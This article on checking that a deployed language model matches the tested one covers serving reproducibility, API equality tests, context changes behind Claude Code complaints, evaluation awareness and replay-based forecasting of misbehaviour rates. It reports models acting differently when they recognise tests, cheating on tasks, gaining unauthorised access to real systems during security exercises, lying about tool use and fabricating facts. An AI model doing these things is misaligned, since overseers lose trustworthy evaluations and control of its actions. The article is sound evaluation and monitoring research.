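|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 8-bit cache | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
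| Wrong random seed | 100 tokens | Does not check sampling |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reached with 10,000 tokens | Does not check sampling |

Detecting 4-bit weights almost perfectly, with at most 1 per cent false alarms, took more data, about 1,000 tokens for Token-DiFR and 4 for Activation-DiFR. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the correct systems ran on different GPUs and so differed from one another. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

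Activation-DiFR cannot detect a bug like the one in top-k, since it checks only the calculation that leads up to the choice of a token. Token-DiFR can, but averaging its scores may hide a rare fault. In a benchmark, the researchers simulated a bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1 per cent of the time. On the Qwen model, the average score did not reveal the bug, but a version that counted only the very largest gaps revealed it with 10,000 tokens, so both scores are worth tracking.

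Someone must also decide how much difference to accept. For the Qwen model, a second inference program with the correct weights and settings differed from the reference about as much as a system with an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left this second program out of their main set of correct systems. If the shop tested its assistant with one program and deployed it with the other, its engineers would have to decide whether the test results still applied.

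Both checks require the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't run them. Token-DiFR also requires the provider's sampling code and seeds, except at temperature zero, where the verifier only has to check that each token was the most likely one. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to audit five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's outputs were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit model it advertised. The other three companies' outputs differed more. Two of these companies used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

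### Reproducing every bit

An exact comparison removes the need for a threshold. The batch-invariant kernels described earlier make this possible but slow the server down. Cankaya showed that ordinary kernels usually give identical bits too, as long as the verifier reproduces these conditions:

1. the model of GPU, though not the individual card;
2. the exact weights, in the quantised format that the server uses;
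3. the way the server divides the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating replies;
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass (one run through the network, which produces the next token for every request in the batch).

The exception is a kernel that uses *atomic addition*, which lets parallel threads add their partial results to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. That order depends on small timing differences, so the rounding can change even when all five conditions are the same. Cankaya found the problem only in certain kernels for models with integer weights. One quantised version of Qwen3-8B gave different results from run to run with one kernel but identical results with another, so changing the kernel may be enough to fix the problem.

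Batch size is the only condition on the list that changes from moment to moment. Recording it adds one integer per forward pass, which is almost no overhead. If the server processes prompts for some requests while generating replies for others in the same pass, the log must also include each request's stage and length.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of several Nvidia chips, including how their matrix units cut off digits and the lookup tables the chips use for functions such as exponentials. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU. The emulator also reproduced a full pass through the model.

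So far the emulator covers only Nvidia chips and models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes most of the largest models. It also failed on some short prompts on the H100, where Nvidia's library switches to a proprietary kernel. Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample. By Cankaya's estimates, recomputing 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take at least 30 server processors for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

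Random samples work well here because a single mismatch is informative. Suppose a routing error affects 0.8 per cent of requests, and the wrong servers produce different bits. The chance that at least one of 500 randomly chosen requests is affected is

1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 0.98.

A benchmark with twice as many questions would almost certainly miss the same error. The 500 requests should come from many different users, because sticky routing may send all of one user's requests to the same server.

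### Testing through an API

Customers of a hosted model usually have only its API, but they can still test whether two sets of replies seem to come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model. They counted how often two replies had the same token or character at the same position. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the sources probably differ.

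With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for changes such as quantisation and watermarking. Each reply was up to 50 tokens long, so the test used up to 12,500 tokens from each source, far more than Token-DiFR needed to detect 4-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, the test detected differences from Meta's released weights in 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

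A deployed model's replies may differ from the advertised model's because of an ordinary choice, such as a different default temperature. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to allow for this. The tester measures how unlikely each reply is under a local copy of the advertised model, fits a single temperature to all the replies, and counts those that are still very unlikely. A change of settings usually affects every reply, whereas sending some requests to a cheaper model produces a few very unlikely ones.

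On 26 services that appeared to be honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, its detection rate for providers that replaced 10 per cent of their replies was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 cases. The method of Gao and colleagues, adapted to accept the same range of honest settings, detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison. API-TAIL failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it doesn't help with closed models.

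A customer without the weights can compare the API's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. In tests on open models, averaging these values was enough to detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the equality test. However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

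Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the output tokens. They send prompts at temperature zero for which the most likely tokens are nearly tied, so a small change to the model can alter the output, as can rounding. Over 23 days they monitored 53 services and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

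This method is very sensitive to changes that affect every request, but it sends only 15 requests a day. A routing error that affected 0.8 per cent of requests would affect at least one of the 15 on about 11 per cent of days, and a single odd reply would be easy to dismiss. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial "shadow" APIs, cautions that passing an equality test does not guarantee that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that a dishonest reseller may recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic.

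### What to record, and what a match proves

For each release, a team that runs its own model should keep:

1. a cryptographic hash of the weight files in their deployed format, and the precision of the cache;
2. the type and number of chips, and how the server divides the model among them;
3. the versions of the compiler, libraries, serving software and custom kernels, with every optional setting (the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags during its investigation);
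4. the sampling code and its settings, including temperature, top-k, penalties, format restrictions and the rule for assigning seeds, which Cankaya's list leaves out because it covers only the arithmetic;
5. the routing rules and the configuration of each group of servers;
6. the tokens and logits for a few hundred reference requests, short and long, at several batch sizes.

For each production request, the log should hold the exact input tokens, the seed, the output tokens, the server that handled it and the batch sizes. Tibo describes how a similar link let engineers trace a user's complaint to the exact hardware involved. After a release, the team should send the reference requests through the same entry point that customers use and make sure they reach every hardware type and server group.

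If the results match bit for bit, the production system computed the tested function on those requests. A statistical match supports only the weaker conclusion that any difference was too small or too rare for the test to detect. A mismatch doesn't prove that the service has become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much two services' replies differed and how much their accuracy differed on a coding benchmark.

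A match does not show that the function behaves well, because a faithful deployment reproduces the tested assistant's mistakes. The bits will still match if someone has deleted the refund policy from the system prompt, because the verifier starts from the tokens the model received.

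## Checking the context the model receives

A model with fixed weights, seed and arithmetic will still behave differently if its context changes. For example, if a customer asks to return shoes bought three weeks ago, a shop's AI assistant should say yes if its context contains a 30-day return policy and no if it contains a 14-day one.

The shop wants the answer to change here, but other changes to the context do unintended damage. Comparing tokens with a trusted copy of the model can't reveal this damage, so engineers have to check the context separately. Most of the context is plain text and ordinary settings, which they can log and compare.

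### What to inventory

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish an agent's state from the context of a single model call. The state covers the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory, the available tools, and surroundings such as databases and the clock. Before each call, software selects some of this material and turns it into one sequence of tokens. Two requests that look identical to a customer can therefore reach the model as different inputs.

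An inventory for the shop might look like this:

| Element | How it could change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Someone adds a line about tone | The full text and its version |
| Tools and permissions | The refund tool, which could only look up refunds, can now pay them | Tool descriptions and access rights |
| Retrieved text | A search returns last year's returns policy | The passages and their document versions |
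| Memory | A note from an old conversation mentions a refund | The stored notes, and the rules for adding and deleting them |
| Reasoning setting | A new default makes the model reason for less time before it replies | The value sent with each request |
| Environment state | A parcel arrives between two lookups | The tool results, or a snapshot of the database |

Environment state affects the model indirectly, through tool results. If the agent looks up an order at 9 a.m. and again at noon, it may get different text even with a fixed seed, because the database can change in between. Hydari and Iqbal suggest testing with snapshots or recorded tool results. Recorded results only work while the agent makes the same calls, though. If a new prompt leads it to look up the customer's address instead of the order, the recording won't contain a result for that call.

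### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. People who used the same models directly through the API were not affected because their requests did not pass through that software. The serving system, where bugs had damaged Claude's replies in 2025, was working properly.

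The earliest change was to the reasoning setting. Claude Code sends an effort level with each request, and at higher levels the model reasons for longer before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because at high effort some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company decided the shorter waits were worth it. Users disagreed, and most stayed on the default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting. The company reversed the change on 7 April. An average over test tasks may have understated the loss for people who mostly bring the agent hard problems.

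Claude's reasoning from earlier turns normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. By the third turn after a break, for example, the context should have held the reasoning from the previous two turns, but it held only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code also deleted the reasoning behind the current work. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing its stored computations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

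Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and the staff's own daily use all failed to catch this bug. One reason is that it appeared only in stale sessions, which tests that start a fresh session and finish within a few minutes never create. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code along with the other code it depended on, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

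The last change was two sentences in the system prompt. Because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, Anthropic instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss on the evaluations the company had chosen, and Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests had not detected this drop because none of them measured the affected ability.

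A loss of this size is also easy to miss by chance. Suppose an agent solves 70 per cent of its tasks, and a new line in the prompt lowers this to 67 per cent. If engineers try each prompt on a separate set of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.43/n). The drop equals two standard errors when n is about 1,900. Engineers need fewer tasks if they run both prompts on the same ones, because they can ignore every task on which the outcome stayed the same.

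The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

### How much wording matters

The instruction about length was short, so perhaps any small change to a prompt could do similar harm. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks using greedy decoding. It put each question into 12 templates that differed in wording and format but not in content.

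The scoring method strongly affected how much accuracy varied between prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates when the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The standard deviation fell to half a point when Gemma-2 wrote an answer and another language model judged whether it was right. The ranking of the models also became much more consistent across templates. A shop that searches its assistant's replies for the exact phrase "we will refund you" could likewise blame a new prompt for a failure when only the phrasing has changed.

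But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27 per cent of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the least agreement, the share was 48 per cent. Similarly, a reworded system prompt could move the false promises from one group of customers to another without changing the shop's overall failure rate.

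The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and reports that minor changes in wording can still change performance a lot. Prompts that did better on average were also more consistent when the wording changed, so the shop doesn't necessarily have to choose between performance and consistency. The templates changed only how a question was presented, whereas Anthropic's instruction changed what the model had to do. So instructions that limit length, reasoning or tool use probably need more testing than punctuation changes.

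### When the context reveals a test

A test conversation may contain signs that it is a test, such as an invented company, a tidy puzzle or a revealing file name. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise these signs. Because the signs are part of the context, a recognisable test gives the model a different input from the one it would get in production.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests were. They took records of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT conversations and from standard evaluations of safety, coding and mathematics, then asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 whether each record came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations.

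Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

An invented worst case shows how much this could distort a test. In it, the shop's assistant makes a forbidden promise in 1 of every 1,000 conversations it treats as real and in none it treats as tests, and it tells the two apart as well as the detector did. It would treat at most 1.1 per cent of test conversations as real, so the shop would expect from the tests at most 11 forbidden promises in a month of 1,000,000 conversations. In use, the assistant would treat 94.6 per cent of conversations as real and make about 946 forbidden promises that month, over nine times what the shop can tolerate.

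The detector had been told to look for tests, but a model in the middle of a task may not consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In the two groups of evaluations designed to reveal misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how the oversight process works, appeared in 62 and 76 per cent of samples from those two groups, and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

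When the researchers gave the model the openings of real conversations and had it write the next reply, all three measures came within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. OpenAI uses this kind of replay to forecast rates of misbehaviour. The figures for real use come only from ChatGPT customers who let the company use their conversations, and they exclude businesses, the API and conversations with attached files. These figures may not hold for an assistant like the shop's.

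Later models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this evaluation invariance. If a model behaved this way, the 96 per cent figure would matter little to someone reading the test results.

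Anthropic has published a measurement that relates more closely to behaviour. An automated investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audit conversations, and a judge scored whether the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The evidence linked that belief to a choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

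*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes a study at OpenAI of agents that come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, contrary to the obvious worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

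Hsu and Arnesen then deliberately changed the context. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was testing made them do substantially better, and giving them a false purpose made them do substantially worse. The agents' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than knowing that it was a test. The first result is hard to interpret, though, because an agent that has already recognised a test learns nothing new from being told.

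A small experiment by a LessWrong user gave a different result for a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts the model to cheat, and added a line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. The mention of behaviour is also a strong hint about the purpose of the test, so the result may fit with OpenAI's better than it first appears to.

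Since tests can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, the shop can't correct for the error by adding a safety margin to its results. It can instead make its tests look like real traffic, with ordinary spelling mistakes, plausible order numbers and the same tools and prompt the assistant has when serving customers. It can then rerun the same conversations with an added line saying that they test for false refund promises. If that line changes the failure rate, the assistant's behaviour depends on the conversation's apparent purpose, and results from recognisable tests are a poor guide to real use.

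### When the context is false

A system prompt can also describe the model's surroundings wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

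Anthropic found these three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

The system prompt contradicted the environment state. Both had been there from the start, so comparing versions would not have shown a change. Someone had to compare the prompt with the actual network to find the contradiction. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A script could do part of this by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine and cancelling the run if the connection succeeds.

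The false prompt does not fully explain the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. It based this conclusion partly on rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts after editing some of the evidence. When engineers added clues that Opus 4.7's actions were not authorised, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued even when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

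Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

The shop could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If the assistant's prompt describes the refund tool as in test mode but the tool is connected to the live payment system, an assistant that follows its prompt may send real money.

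### A procedure for checking context

1. **Give the whole context a version.** The version should cover the system prompt, tool list, permissions, retrieval settings, memory rules and reasoning setting together, and the log should link each conversation to its version.

2. **Check that the prompt is true.** For each statement about the surroundings, such as "you cannot issue refunds", an engineer should try the action with the assistant's own access rights and confirm that it fails.

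3. **Vary one element at a time.** The team runs the same requests with the same seeds, and changes a single line, tool or setting. It should repeat this for every model it uses, as Anthropic now does for each change to Claude Code's system prompt. Testing single changes can miss combinations, and Anthropic says that its instruction about length did harm together with other changes to the prompt. A prompt with ten optional lines has 2^10 = 1,024 versions, too many to test thoroughly, so the team should at least test the exact combination it plans to release. It can then remove each line from that version in turn.

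4. **Test long and resumed sessions.** For every time limit in the software, the test should pause a session for slightly less and slightly more than the limit, then continue for several turns. Moving the test system's clock forward saves the wait. At each turn, the test should inspect the context as well as the reply. An assistant can give a good answer with half its memory missing, but a missing block of text is plain to see in the log.

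5. **Use what customers use.** Anthropic plans to have more of its staff work with the exact public version of Claude Code, because internal features and experiments can hide a fault or create one.

6. **Release gradually, one change at a time.** The shop could give a new context to 1 per cent of its customers and wait before extending it. Choosing by customer, rather than by conversation, keeps a resumed session on the same version. In a week, this group would have about 2,300 conversations. A fault that affects 1 conversation in 100 would appear about 23 times, but one that affects 1 in 10,000, the most the shop can tolerate, would probably not appear at all.

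## Estimating failure rates by replaying production inputs

Once the shop knows that its deployed assistant is the one it tested and that the context is right, it can estimate how often the assistant fails. The shop tolerates a forbidden refund promise in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. It can check this directly by drawing real conversations at random, having the assistant answer them and counting the failures, but this takes more conversations than most test sets contain.

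### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of all conversations, and the shop tests n conversations drawn at random from its traffic. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5 per cent for some value of p, a clean result is good evidence against that value. The largest p that the shop can't rule out in this way satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

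Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n random inputs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The shop can tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so it needs about 30,000 random conversations without a failure. With only 10,000, the bound would be about 3 in 10,000.

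The 95 per cent confidence level means that an assistant that fails more often than 1 time in 10,000 would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the assistant meets the limit.

A good assistant can fail the test too. If it breaks the refund rule in 1 conversation in 50,000, five times better than required, the chance of 30,000 clean conversations is only about 55 per cent. The shop can make the test fairer by allowing a failure or two in a larger sample:

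| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that the 1-in-50,000 assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |

It has to choose a row before the test starts. If it begins with 30,000 and extends the test after each failure, a bad assistant gets several chances to pass, and the 5 per cent no longer holds.

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. After k failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, so reducing it to about 10 per cent takes 100 failures. If 1 conversation in 10,000 fails, finding 100 failures takes about 1,000,000 conversations, which is the shop's whole traffic for a month.

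Two practical details further increase the number of replies the shop needs to test. First, its limit applies to conversations, but a replay usually regenerates a single reply. If the average conversation has five replies, the failure rate per conversation could be up to five times the rate per reply, so the shop needs 150,000 clean replies to be sure of its limit. Second, the grader, usually another language model, can miss failures. If it misses half of the false promises, the bound from a clean result doubles to 6/n. False alarms are easier to deal with because staff can read the flagged replies. If the grader wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000, they would have 150 to read.

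Some failures are too rare for any affordable sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

which is under 10 per cent. It would take 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would meet that failure about 100 times daily.

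### How deployment simulation works

All this assumes that the shop has real conversations to test on. For a model that nobody has used yet, there are none. But there are plenty of conversations with the model it will replace, and a developer can cut these short and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 rarely took such replays for tests, describe five steps:

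1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. What remains is the prefix.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to production as the team can make it.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
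4. **Freeze and forecast.** The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grading prompt for each item. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that item.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same graders run on real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates with its forecasts.

Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a new model in March. It could take 150,000 prefixes from February, have the new model write one reply to each, and count the forbidden refund promises. Customers would never see these replies.

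The graders must stay the same between the forecast and the comparison. If the shop tightened its definition of a promise in April, the measured rate would change even if the assistant behaved as forecast.

The method simulates only one reply per prefix, so it can't show how a customer would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This result may not hold for an assistant whose failures build up slowly, such as one that gives in after a customer asks for a refund six times. The prefix would contain the old model's first five refusals, even though the new model might have given in earlier.

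### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results.

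The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.1 produced harassment in response to 29.4 per cent of the relevant challenging prompts but in 0.07 per cent of replies in real use. The prompts may still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, which is how the researchers used them.

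Challenging Prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 cases across three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). However, three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

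The forecasts of the rates themselves were often good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
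|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted a real change well in the first three rows, but in the other three the shop would have done better to assume that nothing would change.

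The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was for a large fall in the rate, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted level.

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that forecasts from deployment simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Deployment simulation did better in 11 categories but worse on average. It would have done better on average without the fabricated facts category, but excluding its worst miss after seeing the results is hardly a fair test.

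Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The replay forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This explanation seems right but has limited practical use, because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. A forecast of a large change may be correct, or it may come from an error in the replay.

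The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before looking at the outcomes. The researchers therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but after the model was in use. For the March forecasts, neither the comparison with the previous rates nor the one with Challenging Prompts was statistically significant. The final figures favour deployment simulation over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat that result as confirmation.

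The search for new kinds of misbehaviour found one, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers detected it when they later ran their audit on a replay of that release. Nobody had been looking for it at the time, and a test suite with a fixed list of failures would not have included it. The behaviour was fairly common, so finding it provides little evidence of how sensitive the audit is to rarer problems.

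For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found no new behaviours. To work out what this result could exclude, the researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten such behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and very rarely fewer than ten times. Rarer behaviours could have gone undetected. This bound is weaker than the rule of three would give, because an auditor may need more than one example to recognise a new pattern.

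### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the new model's users send different conversations, or because the replay environment differs from production. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of prefixes, one from conversations with GPT-5.2 and one from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. With these runs, the ratio of forecast to actual rate splits into two factors:

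forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / actual rate)

The first factor compares the same model in the same replay environment on different conversations, so it measures the effect of using old prefixes. The second factor compares the same model on conversations from the same source in different environments, so it would equal 1, apart from sampling noise, if the replay were perfect.

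These factors can cancel out. If old prefixes double the estimated rate of a failure and a faulty environment halves it, the forecast will be right, but the next one may be wrong because the factors may not cancel again.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that its replays used different sampling software from the production service, a mismatch it has since fixed. This resembles the mismatches between tested and deployed systems described earlier, except that here the fault was in the test system.

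Before it forecasts anything, the shop can check its replay environment with little effort. It can replay February's conversations with the model that was running in February and compare the failure rate with the rate in February's actual replies. The prefixes and the model are the same, so any difference larger than chance would explain must come from the replay environment. If the log has 30 failures in 100,000 replies and the replay has 3, there is no point in replaying conversations with the new model until the shop knows why.

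The choice of prefixes had less effect than the researchers expected, perhaps because people used the successive GPT-5 models in similar ways. The researchers sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models. Sampling the most recent conversations may therefore be better. This evidence is rough because OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks.

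### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. If the shop replays a refund request with the live payment system connected, the new assistant might issue a real refund to a customer whose case closed in February. If the shop disconnects the payment system, the assistant gets an error message that it would not get in production, and may behave differently. The shop can instead replay recorded tool results, but only until the new assistant makes a call that the old one didn't make.

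Williams and colleagues used another language model to write the tool results. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. A single task of this kind can involve hundreds of tool calls. The simulator had four sources of information:

- The original session showed it what each tool had returned at the time, including any failures. An identical call could get an identical answer.
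- A copy of the code as it stood when the task began let it run harmless commands for real and return the true output.
- A database of tool calls and results from other sessions showed what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services let it look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four sources. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

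Even if a model can't tell a replay from a real session, the replay may still give the wrong failure rates because the simulator misses some rare but important detail. A more direct check is to replay a model on its own sessions. OpenAI reports that when researchers did this with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". The same set-up predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

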